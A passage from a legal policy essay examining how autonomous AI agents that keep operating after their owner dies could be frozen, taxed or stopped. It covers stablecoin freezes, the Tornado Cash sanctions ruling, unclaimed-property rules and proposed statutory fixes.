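Circle can do that, and so can Tether, which issues a similar coin called USDT. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 federal law that takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers of such coins, known as stablecoins, to be able to freeze them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that issuers must also have the technology to comply with any "lawful order", which can include an order to seize or destroy coins.

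Two Treasury agencies proposed detailed rules in April 2026. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act’s Requirements* (2026), an issuer would have to act only against a coin or wallet it can identify with "reasonable particularity". The photographer could meet that standard, since she has the address she paid. Sidley, another law firm, notes that issuers would not have to monitor transfers between other people's wallets, although their duty to freeze would cover those transfers. So an issuer would not notice that a wallet's owner had died, but would have to act on an order about the wallet.

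Stablecoin issuers already freeze large sums, though some do so more readily than others. Batycka reports in *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* that Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses from 2023 to 2025. Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses, mostly because a court or regulator had ordered it to. ForkLog cites a lower count by the analytics firm Elliptic, about 5,700 wallets holding $2.5 billion across all issuers by the end of 2025. In all these figures, the average frozen wallet holds hundreds of thousands of dollars, so a request involving $6,000 may not get much attention.

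A freeze is also hard to undo. According to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether has unblocked only 3.6% of the addresses it ever blacklisted, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen. The low rate could mean that Tether rarely makes mistakes or that owners rarely prove them. A dead owner cannot object, so an issuer should hold the coins until someone represents the estate.

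### When the code has no owner and no off switch

*Van Loon* shows what happens when there is no supplier to approach. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs on the Ethereum blockchain through smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions automatically. Its developers could at first change its core contracts, but in 2020 they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts.

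In August 2022 the Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. This made it illegal for Americans to deal with its smart contracts. Six users sued. The trial court sided with the government, but in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed.

The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, and that ownership normally includes the right to exclude others. Nobody could exclude anyone from the unchangeable contracts. The North Koreans could still use them because the code kept running despite the sanctions.

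The Treasury replied that its regulations define property to include contracts and services "of any nature", and that Tornado Cash profited from the code much as an inventor profits from a patent. The court answered that everything on the regulatory list is something people can own. It also found that the fees came from separate, changeable programs, not from the contracts in dispute. Developers could disconnect such programs if they chose to comply with sanctions. Willett acknowledged that the government's concerns were legitimate and left it to Congress to update the law.

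The U.S. Department of the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025 without waiting for Congress, as it told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025). Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision* reports that the department described this as its own choice, and that the users suspected it of trying to avoid a binding judgment so that it could restore the sanctions later. In April the trial court declared the sanctions unlawful anyway. In July the Eleventh Circuit set aside a Florida ruling that had upheld them, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. The developers could still be prosecuted, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more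 serious charges.

The decision concerns one word in one statute. An AI agent is also much easier to stop than these contracts, because it needs a computer and a model to run. But its owner could put the agent's savings into an unchangeable contract that paid the agent $500 a week, and nobody could then cancel the payments. If the savings were in USDC, Circle could still freeze the coins, because it keeps control of them wherever they are. Ether, Ethereum's own currency, has no issuer that could freeze it.

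*Van Loon* also raises a problem for the rule of first possession that Fagan favours, even if a bounty is added, because nobody can take control of a program that nobody can change. A new statute could define such code as property and forbid people to use it, but the code would keep running, as it did throughout the sanctions.

### Collecting the money

Suppose Circle freezes the camera agent's wallet with $40,000 in it, and the estate has no other assets and owes 20 buyers $6,000 each. If the buyers share equally, each receives $2,000. If Circle instead destroys $6,000 of the coins and issues new ones to the first buyer who obtains a court order, that buyer recovers the full $6,000 and the other 19 get about $1,789 each. A freeze that leaves the division to the probate court is fairer.

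If nobody claims the money, unclaimed-property law may eventually apply. In most US states, a company that holds a customer's money must hand it to the state if the customer shows no sign of interest for a set period, often three or five years. The state then holds the money for the owner or heirs and can use it in the meantime, which gives states a good reason to enforce these laws.

An AI agent can keep an account's dormancy period from ever ending. Under the Revised Uniform Unclaimed Property Act of 2016, automatic deposits and withdrawals that the owner authorised earlier count as signs of the owner's interest in the account. A dead owner's account could therefore look active for as long as the agent kept using it to pay bills. Money in a wallet that the agent itself controls is even harder to reach, because no company holds it and so none has a duty to hand it over.

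Tax authorities have stronger tools. An estate with at least $600 of gross income in a year must file a federal income tax return, so the agent's profits after the death are taxable even if the heirs don't know about them. The Internal Revenue Service receives weekly updates of the full death file, according to GAO, and could compare them with reports of payments to dead people's tax numbers. A payment company must generally withhold 24% of what it pays a seller who has given no valid tax number. On $50,000 of sales, that is $12,000, which the government collects without knowing who the taxpayer is.

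Tax withholding partly answers Fagan's worry that ownerless agents will undercut businesses that pay tax. It does not cover payments that customers make directly to a wallet. Congress made such payments harder to detect in April 2025, when it repealed a rule that would have required some decentralised trading services to report their users' transactions. Taxes can also leave less for victims, because the federal government's claims are paid before most others when an estate cannot pay its debts.

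Collecting across borders costs more. An executor's authority generally ends at the border, so an American executor may need a separate grant to collect money in England. Courts do not automatically enforce foreign judgments either. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention helps between the EU and the United Kingdom, but the United States has signed it without ratifying it. A stablecoin freeze takes effect everywhere at once, which makes it especially useful when the owner, the host and the victim are in three different countries.

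### Which gaps could a statute close?

Some of the photographer's difficulties come from the law itself. Others arise because nobody notices the death, or because there is too little money.

| Obstacle | Kind of gap | What a statute could do |
|---|---|---|
| A host that receives proof of death need not pause the agent | Law | Require a pause, and protect the host if the report is false |
| Automatic payments keep a dead owner's account active | Law | Count only what a living person does |
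| American companies need not report who owns them | Law | Restore reporting, with an update soon after a death |
| Platforms lack good death records | Detection | Let them check a customer against the full file |
| Nobody knows whose agent it is | Detection | Require registration, though some owners would ignore it |
| No one can change or stop the code | Law and technology | Punish people who release it without an off switch; it cannot stop code already released |
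| A lawsuit costs more than the claim | Money | Let a public official sue for all the victims together |
| The wallet and the estate are empty | Money | Require insurance or a bond in advance |

The first two changes would be cheap and could be made soon. They need no new technology, and they would close gaps that exist only because legislators did not have AI agents in mind. Access to the full death file would help more people but is harder to arrange, because the states own their records and charge for them, and a list of recent deaths is useful to thieves. A service that only confirmed whether an existing customer had died would reduce the risk of theft. The Treasury's system already does something similar by giving agencies the matches rather than the file.

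A statute can do least about the shortage of money once the harm has happened. Even if the marketplace had learned of the death the same day as the bank and closed the shop at once, buyers who had already paid would have had only the money in the wallet to share. The closure would still have protected the photographer, who paid three weeks later.
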